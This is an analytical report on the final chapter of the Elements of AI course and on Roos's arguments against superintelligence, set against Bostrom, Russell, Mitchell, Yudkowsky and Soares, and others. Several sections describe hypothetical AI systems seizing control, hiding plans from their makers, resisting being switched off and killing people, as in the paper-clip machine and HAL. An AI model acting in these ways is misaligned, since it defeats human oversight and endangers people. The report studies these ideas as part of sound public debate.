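# The Elements of AI course on predicting AI's future, the singularity and superintelligence

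## The course and how its final chapter came about, 2017–2018

Elements of AI is a free online course on the basics of artificial intelligence (AI), for people with no knowledge of programming or of mathematics beyond school level. The University of Helsinki and Reaktor, a Finnish technology consultancy, opened it on 14 May 2018. The lead instructor is Teemu Roos, a computer scientist at the university who works on machine learning. The course website credits the original concept to Ville Valtonen, then Reaktor's head of online education. Valtonen later founded MinnaLearn, which is now the university's partner in the course. More than two million people have signed up. The last of the six chapters covers how to treat forecasts about AI and gives reasons not to worry about a takeover by machines. For many students, this was probably their first organised lesson on the subject.

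Roos and Valtonen wanted to reassure people as well as teach them. In *Finland is challenging the entire world to understand AI*, a University of Helsinki news item from September 2018, Roos said the purpose was to "demystify technology and dispel unnecessary fears". In a live chat published in *AI shouldn't be left in the hands of programmers* (Rückwart, 2019), Valtonen said people should be able to discuss AI intelligently and "see the possibilities instead of fears". The Elements of AI home page still gives the founding aim as helping people to be "empowered, not threatened" by the technology.

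The course became famous for its goal of teaching 1% of Finns, about 54,000 people. Valtonen told Rückwart that the team came up with this goal as the launch approached because they needed some kind of goal for the press releases. The team aimed the course at English-speaking Finns of about high-school age and wanted to reach women as much as men. Classes from a couple of Finnish high schools tested the material.

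The designers also tried to counter the science-fiction picture of AI through the course's artwork. Heintz and Roos (2021) explain in *Elements of AI*, a paper on the Swedish edition, that the designers deliberately left out the usual brains printed on circuit boards, all-blue colour schemes and outer space. The course has no video. Students read, do exercises and grade one another's written answers.

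### What a student knows by the last chapter

The six chapters cover what AI is, problem solving, real-world applications, machine learning, neural networks and the impact of AI. Each chapter has three units and takes five to ten hours, according to Aschemann in *Open Online Course Elements of AI*, a European Union page on digital skills. The sixth is titled "Implications". Its contents page, Elements of AI's *Implications*, lists sections on predicting the future and on the effects of AI on society, and a summary. Above them is a motto, credited to Theodore Roosevelt, about knowing the past to be ready for the future.

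Much of the syllabus comes from a course that Roos taught to computer science students. His Finnish lecture notes, *Johdatus tekoälyyn* ("Introduction to AI"; Roos, 2016), cover search, games, probability, machine learning and neural networks, in that order. The online course keeps the order but drops the programming. Logic, signal processing, natural language and robotics had their own chapters in the notes but have none in the online course, though an update on language models (systems trained to predict text) followed in September 2023.

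Search comes first. The student describes a puzzle as a set of states and permitted moves, and a program works outward from the starting state until it reaches the goal. In a two-player game, the positions form a tree. The minimax procedure gives every finished game a value, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, then works backwards, assuming each player always picks their best move. Noughts and crosses is small enough to solve this way. Chess has far too many positions, so a chess program looks a certain number of moves ahead and estimates which player has the better position, typically from the number and placing of the remaining pieces.

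Then comes probability, in the form of Bayes' rule, which tells how far a new piece of evidence should shift a belief:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence turns up if the belief is true than if it is false. A spam filter is this rule applied over and over. Suppose a message is as likely to be spam as not, odds of 1 to 1. A word that occurs five times as often in spam as in ordinary mail moves the odds to 5 to 1, and a second word that is three times as common in spam moves them to 15 to 1. (The multiplication treats the words as independent of each other, which they are not. The filter works tolerably well anyway.)

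The machine learning chapter adds two methods that use examples. A nearest neighbour classifier gives a new item the label of the stored item most similar to it. Regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights chosen to fit past data. A variant called logistic regression turns the sum into a probability. A neural network connects many such weighted sums, each passing its result through a simple function to the next. Training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors.

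The last chapter builds on this material. By then a student has met half a dozen methods, and none has goals of its own. Each is a procedure for a task that a person chose and specified. In *Artificial intelligence needs people*, a University of Helsinki interview for the launch in 2018, Roos said that when a computer beats a human at chess, it only means that somebody has optimised the program for chess. That is a fair description of minimax. It is less clear how well it describes very large neural networks. A modern language model consists of the same kind of weighted sums as a classroom example, but knowing the parts does not tell you what billions of them will do together.

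### How many people get that far

Over 160,000 people signed up within the first year, according to Roos in the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2019). In late 2019, Finland used its presidency of the Council of the European Union to offer the course to every member state in its own language. The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence announced the millionth participant in *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics* in May 2023. Roos's slides, *from AI Literacy to AI Agency* (2024), give the most exact count and the number who finished.

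| Date | Sign-ups | Completions | Share finishing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | almost 90,000 | 7,500 | about 8% | University of Helsinki |
| May 2021 | over 680,000 | over 80,000 | about 12% | Heintz and Roos |
| May 2023 | over 1 million | not given | – | FCAI |
| March 2024 | 1,278,151 | 158,543 | 12.4% | Roos |
| July 2026 | over 2 million | not given | – | Aschemann |

So roughly seven in eight of those who register never finish. That is a good result for a course of this kind, since Heintz and Roos cite an average completion rate of 3.1% for courses on edX, a large American platform. Some countries do much better. In Sweden, 19.4% of users finished, and *Interest in AI in Czechia Remains Strong* reports that 11,498 of 37,288 learners in the Czech Republic, or 31%, have a certificate. Universities in both countries have built the course into their teaching, which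 must help.

Publicity for the course often confuses enrolling with completing it. Finland reached its 1% target in four months by counting sign-ups, when only 7,500 people worldwide had finished the course. *State of the artificial*, a feature on the national promotion website thisisFINLAND, reports that more than a million people completed the course, when a million had registered. A statement printed by The Nomad Today in 2021 claimed that about 2% of Finns had completed it. That would be some 110,000 people, more than the worldwide total Heintz and Roos gave in their paper that spring.

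Completions are the better guide to how many people have read the final chapter, though they will miss some who went straight to it, since anyone can read the text without registering. A certificate requires 90% of the exercises, and the course had 25 in 2021, so a graduate could skip at most two. Each of the final chapter's three sections has an exercise, so every graduate must have done at least one of them. If the share of students who finish has stayed near 12%, roughly a quarter of a million people have worked through at least part of the chapter.

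### "Forget about the Terminator already"

Roos had already made the chapter's case on 13 December 2017, five months before the course launched, in a talk titled "Forget about the Terminator already". *The Terminator* is the 1984 film in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity, and Roos uses it as shorthand for every story in which machines turn on people. He asked why people think of the film when they hear about AI, and what harm this does.

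Part of his answer to the first question is already in the 2016 lecture notes. Roos wrote there that films, books, games and the news media tend to dwell on horror scenarios, while academic research deals mostly with single practical problems, such as recommendation systems and self-driving vehicles, and has largely put aside questions like machine consciousness as unfruitful. He made it an early learning goal that students should see the gap between science fiction and the actual state of the field. He also presented the history of AI as a series of disappointed hopes. Researchers believed in neural networks in the 1960s, and in the 1980s they expected logic to solve everything within a few years. Both times progress stalled and funding dried up, in what the field calls an "AI winter". Someone who teaches that history every year will not be quick to believe the next big forecast, whether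 hopeful or dire.

Roos thought the fear did harm in society, science and industry. He explained the harm to society most clearly in the 2018 launch interview. He regretted that the loudest voices in the debate were "the foolhardy optimists and the doomsday prophets", and named discrimination by algorithms as the pressing problem. His example was a program that sorts job applications. It learns from past decisions in which employers seldom chose people of certain nationalities, and starts to screen those people out. Deleting the name, gender and nationality from the application may not help, because the program can pick up the same information from the applicant's choice of words. The chapter follows the same order, covering the future first and then the effects on society.

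Because of the other two harms he attributed to fear of AI, Roos's talk was also a case for funding AI research and putting AI to use, alongside his technical arguments that a takeover would not happen. Many people in Finland agreed with him. The government had launched a national AI strategy that same year, and Heintz and Roos thanked two Finnish ministries, a foundation of the country's technology industry and the European Commission for backing the course. Reaktor sells digital projects to companies. None of this affects whether the technical arguments are sound, but Roos told beginners that the fear was groundless while also believing it was harmful. That belief was an excellent reason to speak up if the fear was groundless, but it might have kept him from noticing if it was not.

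### The ideas the chapter opposes

Narrow AI is built for one task or a small set of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, can handle most intellectual tasks a person can, including ones that are new to it. The course defines general AI more strictly. In the first chapter, which a learner copied out in *Elements of AI Part 1 Chapter 1. What is AI?* (2023), general AI has to handle "any intellectual task". The same passage says that general AI belongs to science fiction and that researchers have practically abandoned it after more than 50 years without progress. This was a strange thing to tell students in 2018, when OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the best-known AI laboratories, had both announced general AI as their goal. The passage was still in the official Greek version, Elements of AI's *Η φιλοσοφία της ΤΝ* ("The philosophy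 of AI"), in June 2024.

Superintelligence is a step further, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The British mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, the machine would be better at it than any human and could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called this process the intelligence explosion, and people have argued over his conclusion ever since. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention humans needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

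The singularity is the point to which an intelligence explosion supposedly leads, where AI improves itself so fast that humans can no longer follow or foresee events. One might expect such a point because, if AI's first redesign of itself takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will fit within four years. If each redesign is harder than the last and takes longer, there is no such point. People use the word loosely, and Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, written by advocates of taking the idea seriously, criticizes the resulting confusion. It defines the singularity as a radical break in human history that is set off by AI more intelligent than people across the board, is over within about a decade, and is practically impossible to foresee.

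The Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a wide public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He worries that a superintelligent system whose goals differ even slightly from ours could be impossible to stop. The existential risk is that such a system could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom separates this concern from the singularity in the opening chapter, *Past developments and present capabilities*, where he writes that the book is not about "exponential growth" or the various notions called the singularity. Showing that progress in AI is not exponential therefore answers some believers in the singularity but does not answer Bostrom, since a machine that took a century to outgrow us could have the wrong goals just as well as one that took a week.

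## What the chapter argues about forecasts, the singularity and superintelligence

The final chapter of Elements of AI teaches students to be wary of forecasts in general as well as of particular ones. The clearest example is in its second section, *The societal implications of AI*, which critiques a famous estimate that 47% of American jobs are at risk from computers. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford published that figure in 2013. They had a group of researchers label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a program on those labels to score 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of workers whose occupations scored above 70%.

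Elements of AI reasonably objects that the number sounds exact to a percentage point although it starts from subjective judgement, and compares the method to holding a licked finger up to the wind. It reminds students of an earlier lesson about estimating life expectancy from a straight line and a small amount of data. The course considers such a study useful for ranking which kinds of work are more exposed than others, though most people remember only the headline.

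Forecasts of human-level AI have an even weaker basis, since there are no past cases to learn from. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) used 95 predicted dates to test two popular jokes about forecasters. They found support for the joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, but no evidence for the joke that forecasters always expect it to arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They also reported that experts did no better than anyone else, but Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed with her.

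If people have been predicting for decades that AI is about 20 years away, another forecast of 20 years is weak evidence of when AI will arrive. This doesn't mean AI is far off. Sceptics have a poor record too, and Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said of a plane for ten passengers that "There will never be a bigger plane built". In a follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases, two of them from critics of AI, the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. Armstrong and his colleagues advised being less certain about predictions of every kind.

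Roos and his colleagues did not always follow such advice. In the University of Helsinki launch interview, Roos expected self-driving cars to be routine in Helsinki within a decade. The course text describes them as on the verge of major commercial use, with progress "incredibly fast" and accelerating, but warns a few paragraphs later that it is hard to tell how soon safe ones will arrive. The claim that "superintelligence will not happen" is also a forecast, so distrust of forecasts cannot support it. Roos gave three separate arguments for it, briefly, in the same interview, which said the course featured "the facts presented in this text and more". This report discusses the arguments as he gave them in the interview.

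### Can superintelligence arise by accident?

Roos's first argument is that existing methods can handle only "fairly narrow duties". He described Watson, the IBM system known for winning a television quiz, as a collection of separate methods, each with its own function, even though it looks like one versatile machine. He had made a similar point in his 2017 Terminator talk, where he said that each new skill needs a different system. So AI, in his account, is not an entity that grows steadily smarter, becomes self-aware on its own and takes over the world.

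This works well as an answer to the film. A student who has just calculated a nearest neighbour classification by hand can see that the procedure only compares items and that nothing in it could become conscious. Running it on more data gives better comparisons.

But the claim that general AI won't arise by accident is much weaker than the claim that it won't arise at all. Human brains are physical systems, so general intelligence is evidently physically possible, and people might build it on purpose. Roos's wording allows for this, since he spoke of "current methods" and called it "unlikely" that AI would surpass humanity. A student could still get from the weaker claim to the stronger one because the course's first chapter states that researchers have practically given up on general AI. If nobody is trying to build it, it could only arise by accident. However, OpenAI and DeepMind are openly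 trying, and the first argument doesn't address deliberate development, which is the main way general AI might arise.

The part about self-awareness matters less than it seems, because a chess program can win without being aware of anything, and Bostrom's worry about a powerful system with the wrong goals does not require awareness either.

A laboratory might also build a more general system on purpose and then find that it can do things nobody asked for. Roos would presumably reply that the methods are calculation that people understand. People do understand the procedure, but the results can be hard to explain. Elements of AI admits this when it discusses discrimination, calling lack of transparency the main difficulty with machine learning. Even with full access, it says, it may be hard to find which part of an algorithm, or of its data, leads to a discriminatory decision. The course asks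 whether a list of nearest neighbours or the weights of a logistic regression would count as the explanation that European data protection law requires, and what would count for a deep neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. It leaves these questions open. It is hard to be sure what a very large program will never do if it is hard to explain why a much smaller one rejected a job application.

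### Would self-improvement run away?

Roos's second argument was against the intelligence explosion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about advanced AI for many years, says in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* that the explosion would start with a machine that is better than humans at designing AI. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction loosely adapted from Bostrom's book, devotes one of its three parts to the "hard takeoff", in which the explosion happens very quickly.

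Roos replied that computers' capacity grows exponentially but their ability to solve problems does not. Chess shows what he means. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so a plain minimax program that looks one move further ahead must examine about 35 times as many positions. That takes roughly five doublings of computer speed. If speed doubles every two years, a decade of exponential progress in hardware buys one extra move. (Real chess programs skip most of the hopeless lines, and do better than this.)

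He drew the same lesson from science, where the easier discoveries come first and the remaining, more complicated problems take more and more effort. An AI that improved itself would also face ever harder problems, which would slow it down.

Whether they would slow it down enough is a question about numbers. Suppose that each time the AI doubles its ability, it also does research twice as fast, but that the next doubling takes *k* times as much work as the last. Then each doubling takes *k*/2 times as long as the one before:

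$$t_{n+1} = \frac{k}{2}\, t_n$$

Let the first doubling take one year. Ten doublings make the system about a thousand times as able as it was at the start.

| *k* | First three doublings (years) | Time for ten doublings | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1.5, 2.25 | 113 years | progress slows down |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 10 years | steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.75, 0.56 | 3.8 years | progress speeds up |

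In the last row, the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into four years. Physical limits would eventually stop any real machine from doubling, but it could double a great many times before reaching them.

When *k* is between 1 and 2, every doubling is harder than the last, as Roos said, but progress still speeds up because the researcher improves faster than the problems get harder. Roos's premise is true whenever *k* is greater than 1. His conclusion requires *k* to be at least 2, and ruling out exponential growth requires it to be more than 2. Neither he nor the course estimates *k*. The history of science alone cannot settle the question, because human researchers do not become twice as clever each time they make a discovery.

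Bostrom treats the same question in *Superintelligence* as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Recalcitrance is constant when *k* = 2. Going from 1 to 2 adds one unit of ability and going from 2 to 4 adds two, so if every unit takes the same effort, each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last. Bostrom suspected that recalcitrance might even fall for a while near the human level, because a system that had just learned to read well could read whole libraries, and its owners could buy it more hardware. He expected that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. His arguments are reasons to take a low *k* seriously, but he had not measured it either.

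The simple model probably overstates the case for an explosion, because it assumes that a system with twice the ability does research twice as fast, while much of research consists of waiting for experiments. If half of the time goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, even a machine that thought infinitely fast would only double the pace. Once the pace is close to that limit, each doubling of ability takes about *k* times as long as the one before, so progress eventually slows down whenever *k* is greater than 1, which supports Roos's conclusion better than his own argument does.

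The model also makes Roos's argument look stronger than it is, because progress that slows down can still be quick. Suppose *k* is still 3, but the first doubling takes a week instead of a year. Ten doublings then take 113 weeks, a little over two years. Growth is slower than exponential throughout, but people would still end up living with a system about a thousand times as able as the original.

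Roos also doubted that AI would surpass "the collective intelligence of people", because culture lets people solve problems using what others have worked out and passed on. This is the right comparison, since no single genius does the work of a whole research community. But a machine may not have to match that community alone. Programs can read much of human culture because it is written down, and software can be copied, so one AI that succeeded at research could become a hundred thousand as soon as someone found enough computers to run them.

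Human intelligence may already be close to the best possible, in which case self-improvement would soon reach its limit. Sotala examined this possibility in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017). He started from research on human experts, who rely on recognising patterns and imagining how events might unfold, and asked how far a machine could improve on both. He found that the difficulty of predicting the world limits any mind, but he still thought AI could do substantially better than people. He did not work out how hard each step would be.

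### The paper-clip machine

Roos's third argument answers a thought experiment that Bostrom published in 2003. Roos told it as the story of a factory whose owners put an AI in charge and instruct it to make as many paper clips as possible, as cheaply as possible. The AI studies the statistics, notices that it can make more clips when fewer humans compete with it for raw materials, and begins to kill people. In Bostrom's version, the machine goes on to turn the Earth and then more and more of space into paper-clip factories. It acts against people because they are made of useful material and might switch it off, not because it hates them.

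The story illustrates the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI goals that match what people want. The owners wanted a reasonable number of paper clips and everything else they cared about left as it was, but they wrote down only the part about clips.

Roos called the scenario unrealistic because, to escape human control, an AI would need to know people well enough to see that paper clips are "not our sole goal in life". It does look contradictory that the machine in the story can outwit all of humanity but cannot grasp what a factory owner means by an order.

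Bostrom had already answered this in his book. The machine may fully understand what its makers meant, but its goal is to make paper clips, and knowing that people would be horrified only helps it hide its plans from them. Bostrom's general claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

Roos is right that a machine able to defeat us would not misunderstand us, but he gave no argument that a machine that understands what people want would want it too. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and pointed out that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. They may well be right, but then it is hard to see why intelligence should bring a desire to help. Even without wanting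 power for its own sake, the paper-clip machine takes control because control is useful for making clips, as it would be for most other goals.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, thinks that engineers would have to build in the missing step. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposes machines that aim only to satisfy people's preferences but start out unsure what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it assigns a plan an 80% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead without asking, the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it asks first, and the owner vetoes the plan in the bad case, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. A machine that was certain of its goal would gain nothing by asking. The calculation assumes that the owner can tell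 a good plan from a bad one, which is a lot to assume if the machine is much cleverer. Russell's machine would behave as Roos expects a clever machine to, but only because somebody designed it that way.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, defended a view close to Roos's in a 2019 New York Times essay, *We Shouldn't Be Scared by "Superintelligent A.I."* She was replying to Russell, who had imagined an AI that is told to reduce carbon dioxide and does so by getting rid of people. Mitchell doubted that such an AI could exist. She argued that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, and that its common sense, emotions, desires and sense of self cannot easily be separated. If so, nobody can isolate the problem-solving, make it superhuman and give it a single crude goal.

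This supplies the step that Roos left out and is the best support for his third argument. But it rests on the one kind of general intelligence we know, which evolved in social animals that had to get along with each other. It also fits poorly with his first argument, that skills can exist separately and a program can play superb chess with no common sense or desires. Mitchell could answer that such programs are narrow because they lack these things, and that general intelligence comes only when skills, common sense and desires are combined. That may be true, but in 2018 nobody had a general machine to test it on.

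Elements of AI includes a small example of misaligned goals in its discussion of algorithmic bias. LinkedIn asked users who searched for "Andrea" whether they had meant "Andrew". Some people clicked on Andrew's profile, perhaps out of curiosity, which led the system to promote Andrew further. The system was optimizing for clicks, but its users wanted to find Andrea. It was too simple to understand what anyone wanted, so the example doesn't settle the disagreement between Roos and Bostrom, but it shows how easily the goal people write down differs from the one they have in mind.

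### The problems the course puts first

Roos also objected on practical grounds that stories about a takeover draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. Students read that algorithmic bias "isn't a hypothetical threat conceived by academic researchers". The chapter's second section also covers forged video and voices, privacy, and work. One of its examples is a large set of film ratings that Netflix released without names. Researchers at the University of Texas showed that they could identify users by matching their ratings with public ones on another website. Roos was fairly hopeful about bias. He told the University of Helsinki that discrimination would be easier to remove from data than from people, because people, unlike data, can lie to make themselves look better.

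Zador and LeCun make the same complaint about distraction in Scientific American, and they list the possible loss of 47% of American jobs among the real dangers. The course uses that figure as an example of false precision, which shows that people can also exaggerate dangers that don't involve killer robots.

Whether takeover stories crowd out other concerns is a question about how people behave, and the answer has no bearing on whether a takeover is possible. A doctor may reasonably treat a broken leg before looking into a patient's family history of heart disease, but the broken leg is no evidence about the heart. The chapter's order of priorities therefore depends on its three earlier arguments. If those arguments fail, present harms are still real, but the chapter has left out a risk that students should hear about.

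The chapter's remedies are mostly matters for governments: data protection law, a broad education for young people, retraining throughout working life, and perhaps shorter working hours, which the course team thinks will require public policy. The course's closing summary therefore tells students that the key decisions about AI are political. It also quotes John Connor, who leads the human resistance against the machines in the *Terminator* films.

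## Roos, the course and the public dispute over AI catastrophe since 2019

In his interviews and talks from 2020 to 2024, Roos mainly discussed AI that people already use. He mentioned a machine takeover chiefly as a picture he wanted newspapers to stop printing. In 2020, when he was a new professor, the University of Helsinki interviewed him for *Artificial intelligence facilitates and increases efficiency, but does not replace humans*. Roos said he studied how to automate intelligence, which "does not mean replacing human intellect", and that AI was meant to make people's work easier and more effective. He thought the systems that most affect people's lives were probably the ones that choose the news and other content on their screens.

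Roos was describing the purpose of the work, but the university's headline writer turned that into a general claim about what AI does. People can end up using a tool in ways that differ from its purpose. A company that buys a program to help its staff may find that it needs fewer employees, and Elements of AI warns that jobs such as driving a truck or a taxi could disappear within a few years.

In January 2022 Roos was the guest on *Make AI boring again*, a podcast episode from Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels. He and the hosts, Giuseppe Porcaro and Mario Mariniello, discussed how AI education could improve working life and make society more equal. In April the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) published an interview with him, *Sci-fi imagery linked to artificial intelligence tells the wrong story*, in which he complained about the glowing blue brains and menacing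 robots that illustrate most articles on AI. He warned journalists not to use Terminator pictures if they wanted to interview him again.

He complained that the pictures keep people from noticing that AI is already in use almost everywhere. He said they also put off people whose knowledge the field needs, such as his wife, a doctor, who changes the channel whenever science fiction comes on. He also thought they mislead politicians, who may try to write laws as if AI were something that might arrive one day.

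The last complaint is the most serious, but Roos gave no example of a law that had gone wrong in this way. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act a year earlier, and it included rules for software that sorts job applications, the same example Roos had used in 2018. Finnish politicians could also read *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* ("AI solutions today and in the future"), a report for their parliament's Committee for the Future by Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues (2022). Roos was one of its twenty authors.

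Roos also told FCAI that pictures of brains are misleading because AI is a tool, like a hammer or a pocketknife. The comparison is fair for a spam filter but fits a chess program less well, because a chess program works out its own moves.

By March 2024 Roos was describing the aim of AI education differently. In his talk on AI literacy and agency, he showed a chart with one axis for attitudes towards AI, from negative to positive, and another from passive to active. He argued that teachers should move people from passive to active, but should not necessarily try to make them more positive about AI. He ranked access to technology below literacy and literacy below agency, an ordering he credited to his colleague Matti Tedre. His example of stopping at access was One Laptop per Child, a project founded in 2005 in the hope that cheap computers would transform schooling. He also said that decisions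 about ethics and regulation are political and that researchers cannot make them for other people.

This is a real change from 2018, when he wanted to "dispel unnecessary fears". Dispelling fear means moving people along the first axis. The new aim is easier to defend, because it does not depend on the fears being groundless. But it suits questions for citizens to decide, such as whether to allow face recognition in schools, better than questions of fact, such as whether a superintelligent machine could escape human control. A teacher has to tell students something about that second question or leave it out.

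The slides cover bias, polarisation and misinformation but do not mention extinction or superintelligence. Roos gave the talk ten months after hundreds of researchers and executives publicly warned of extinction, but his choice of subject does not show whether he agreed with them.

### What changed in the course

The September 2023 update on language models came ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two members of the course team, Laura Bruun of MinnaLearn and Eva Suomi of the University of Helsinki, described their approach in the University of Luxembourg's *To demystify and democratize AI!* (2024). They recalled that some people used to fear that robots would take over, and said the course could explain what AI really is and what good and bad effects it can have. Asked whether the benefits outweigh the risks, they said they were "not here to judge" but to help people decide for themselves.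 They also mentioned that some people think AI could become a new species, and commented only that it was very hard to say where things would end, a much more open position than in the first chapter, where general AI is described as science fiction.

The final chapter was out of date by September 2025. Its section on society still did not mention language models. Elements of AI still told students that imitated voices have "a notable robotic tone" and that automated helpdesks struggle because they cannot recognise speech or parse a sentence. In November 2025, the contents page still listed "About predicting the future" as the chapter's first section, though the title alone does not show whether the wording on the singularity had changed.

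Students in different countries may also be reading different versions. Elements of AI's Irish home page directs visitors to the global edition for the most up-to-date course. The same page invites people who want to understand "how AI will develop" in the coming years, but the course's final chapter says that nobody can predict the future of AI.

### The letters of 2023

Within months of ChatGPT's release, well-known scientists were voicing the fear that Roos had tried to dispel. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They were worried about the effects on jobs and about the possibility that AI was already on a path to superintelligence that could threaten civilisation,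 according to Taylor (2023), in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*.

On 30 May more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, listed OpenAI head Sam Altman, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories.

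The signatories did not explain in their one-sentence statement how AI might cause extinction or how likely they thought it was, so the statement's force comes almost entirely from their names. It showed that the worry was no longer confined to philosophers and film-makers, but not that the worry was correct. Altman seemed to be both the foolhardy optimist and the doomsday prophet that Roos had complained about in 2018, since he was building the technology as fast as he could while saying that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us".

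Goudarzi asked why people who fear a technology this much keep releasing and improving it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought they were putting on a show. She wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from what their companies were doing, including taking people's data, wasting energy and spreading bias. A less cynical explanation is that each company expects its rivals to go ahead anyway. Bender's explanation fits the company heads better than it fits Hinton, who had left Google earlier that month.

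Roos and Bender both object that catastrophe stories draw attention away from present harm. Roos blames films and picture editors, while Bender blames companies that profit from the distraction. If Bender is right about the motive, we should discount the executives' testimony, though companies could exploit their warnings just as easily if they were true.

The largest organised reply came in July from BCS, the British professional body for computing. More than 1,370 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, signed its letter to "counter 'A.I. doom'". They insisted that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about its development and use. Rashik Parmar, the head of BCS, told the press that AI would not "grow up like The Terminator" but would be a trusted co-pilot in work, learning and health care. BCS had already rejected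 the six-month pause, arguing that it was unrealistic and would help bad actors.

Parmar sounds very like Roos in 2017 and even mentions the same film. But the parts of the letter that Taylor reports include none of Roos's technical arguments about narrow methods or the growing difficulty of research. The signatories relied on regulation, a code of conduct and international cooperation. BCS wanted licensed professionals to build AI to recognised standards, and bodies like BCS set professional standards, so the reassuring side had interests too.

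Much of the letter is compatible with the May statement. A person who fears extinction can agree that AI will do great good if people make the right decisions, and may want many of the same rules. The two groups disagree about how bad things could get if people make the wrong ones.

### Obstacles, conflicting orders and the singularity

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that developers cannot precisely choose the goals of the modern AI systems they train, and that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would win any conflict with humanity. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI.

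In their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares address the kind of doubt Roos had expressed about existing methods, under the title *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* They answer that nobody knows whether small changes to current techniques will be enough or the field needs new ideas, but that researchers have a good record of finding new ideas. Computers could barely tell a cat from a car until a neural network called AlexNet did far better than its rivals in 2012. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in 2016, and the company then used a more general version of the method, AlphaZero, to master chess and shogi as well. In 2019 language models could hardly hold a coherent conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that in July 2025 AI systems still had trouble with the video game Pokémon, which requires long-term memory and planning, but they expect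 researchers to overcome that too.

AlphaZero is the best reply to Roos on the list, because he had said that each new skill needs a different system, and AlphaZero learned three games with one method. They were all board games with fixed rules, so it was only a small step towards generality. Yudkowsky and Soares list only the times when researchers got unstuck, which is the opposite fault to that of Roos's history of AI winters. Neither history gives a date, but Yudkowsky and Soares's does show that AI's inability to do something yet is poor evidence that it never will. They add that the field had about six times as many research teams in 2025 as in 2012.

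Arno Solin, a machine learning researcher at Aalto University who also co-wrote the Finnish parliamentary report, is relaxed about a takeover for a different reason. AI depends on people to run its data centres and to make and repair its components, he said in an Aalto University podcast, *Uhkaako tekoäly ihmiskuntaa kuten scifissä?* ("Does AI threaten humanity as in science fiction?"). Until machines control that whole chain, he argued, they would not even in theory have a motive to get rid of people. He said that for now a takeover is pure science fiction. The university posted the episode in March 2026, but Solin's remark about "this year's" Nobel prizes for AI researchers suggests that he recorded it in late 2024.

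The argument is sensible, and unlike Roos's it does not depend on AI staying narrow or on clever machines sharing our aims. But it is mostly about timing, because it weakens a little each time a robot takes over a job in a chip factory or a power station. A machine could also gain power over people while it still needed them, as many human rulers have done.

Solin also accepted more of the opposing case than Roos had. He explained that a system trained by trial and error to get from one place to another first learns to stand up, because standing helps it walk, even though nobody gave it that goal. In the same way, he said, enslaving or destroying humanity becomes a step towards a machine's main goal in the films. The paper-clip machine is based on the same reasoning.

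Solin found HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, much more realistic than the Terminator's military network. HAL has orders to report everything truthfully but also to keep the purpose of the voyage secret from the crew. It cannot do both while the crew are alive and asking questions, so it tries to kill them. He compared the conflict to a bug in a program and thought engineers might have to deal with such problems quite soon. HAL understands its orders, so it is a useful example against Roos's view that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would know better.

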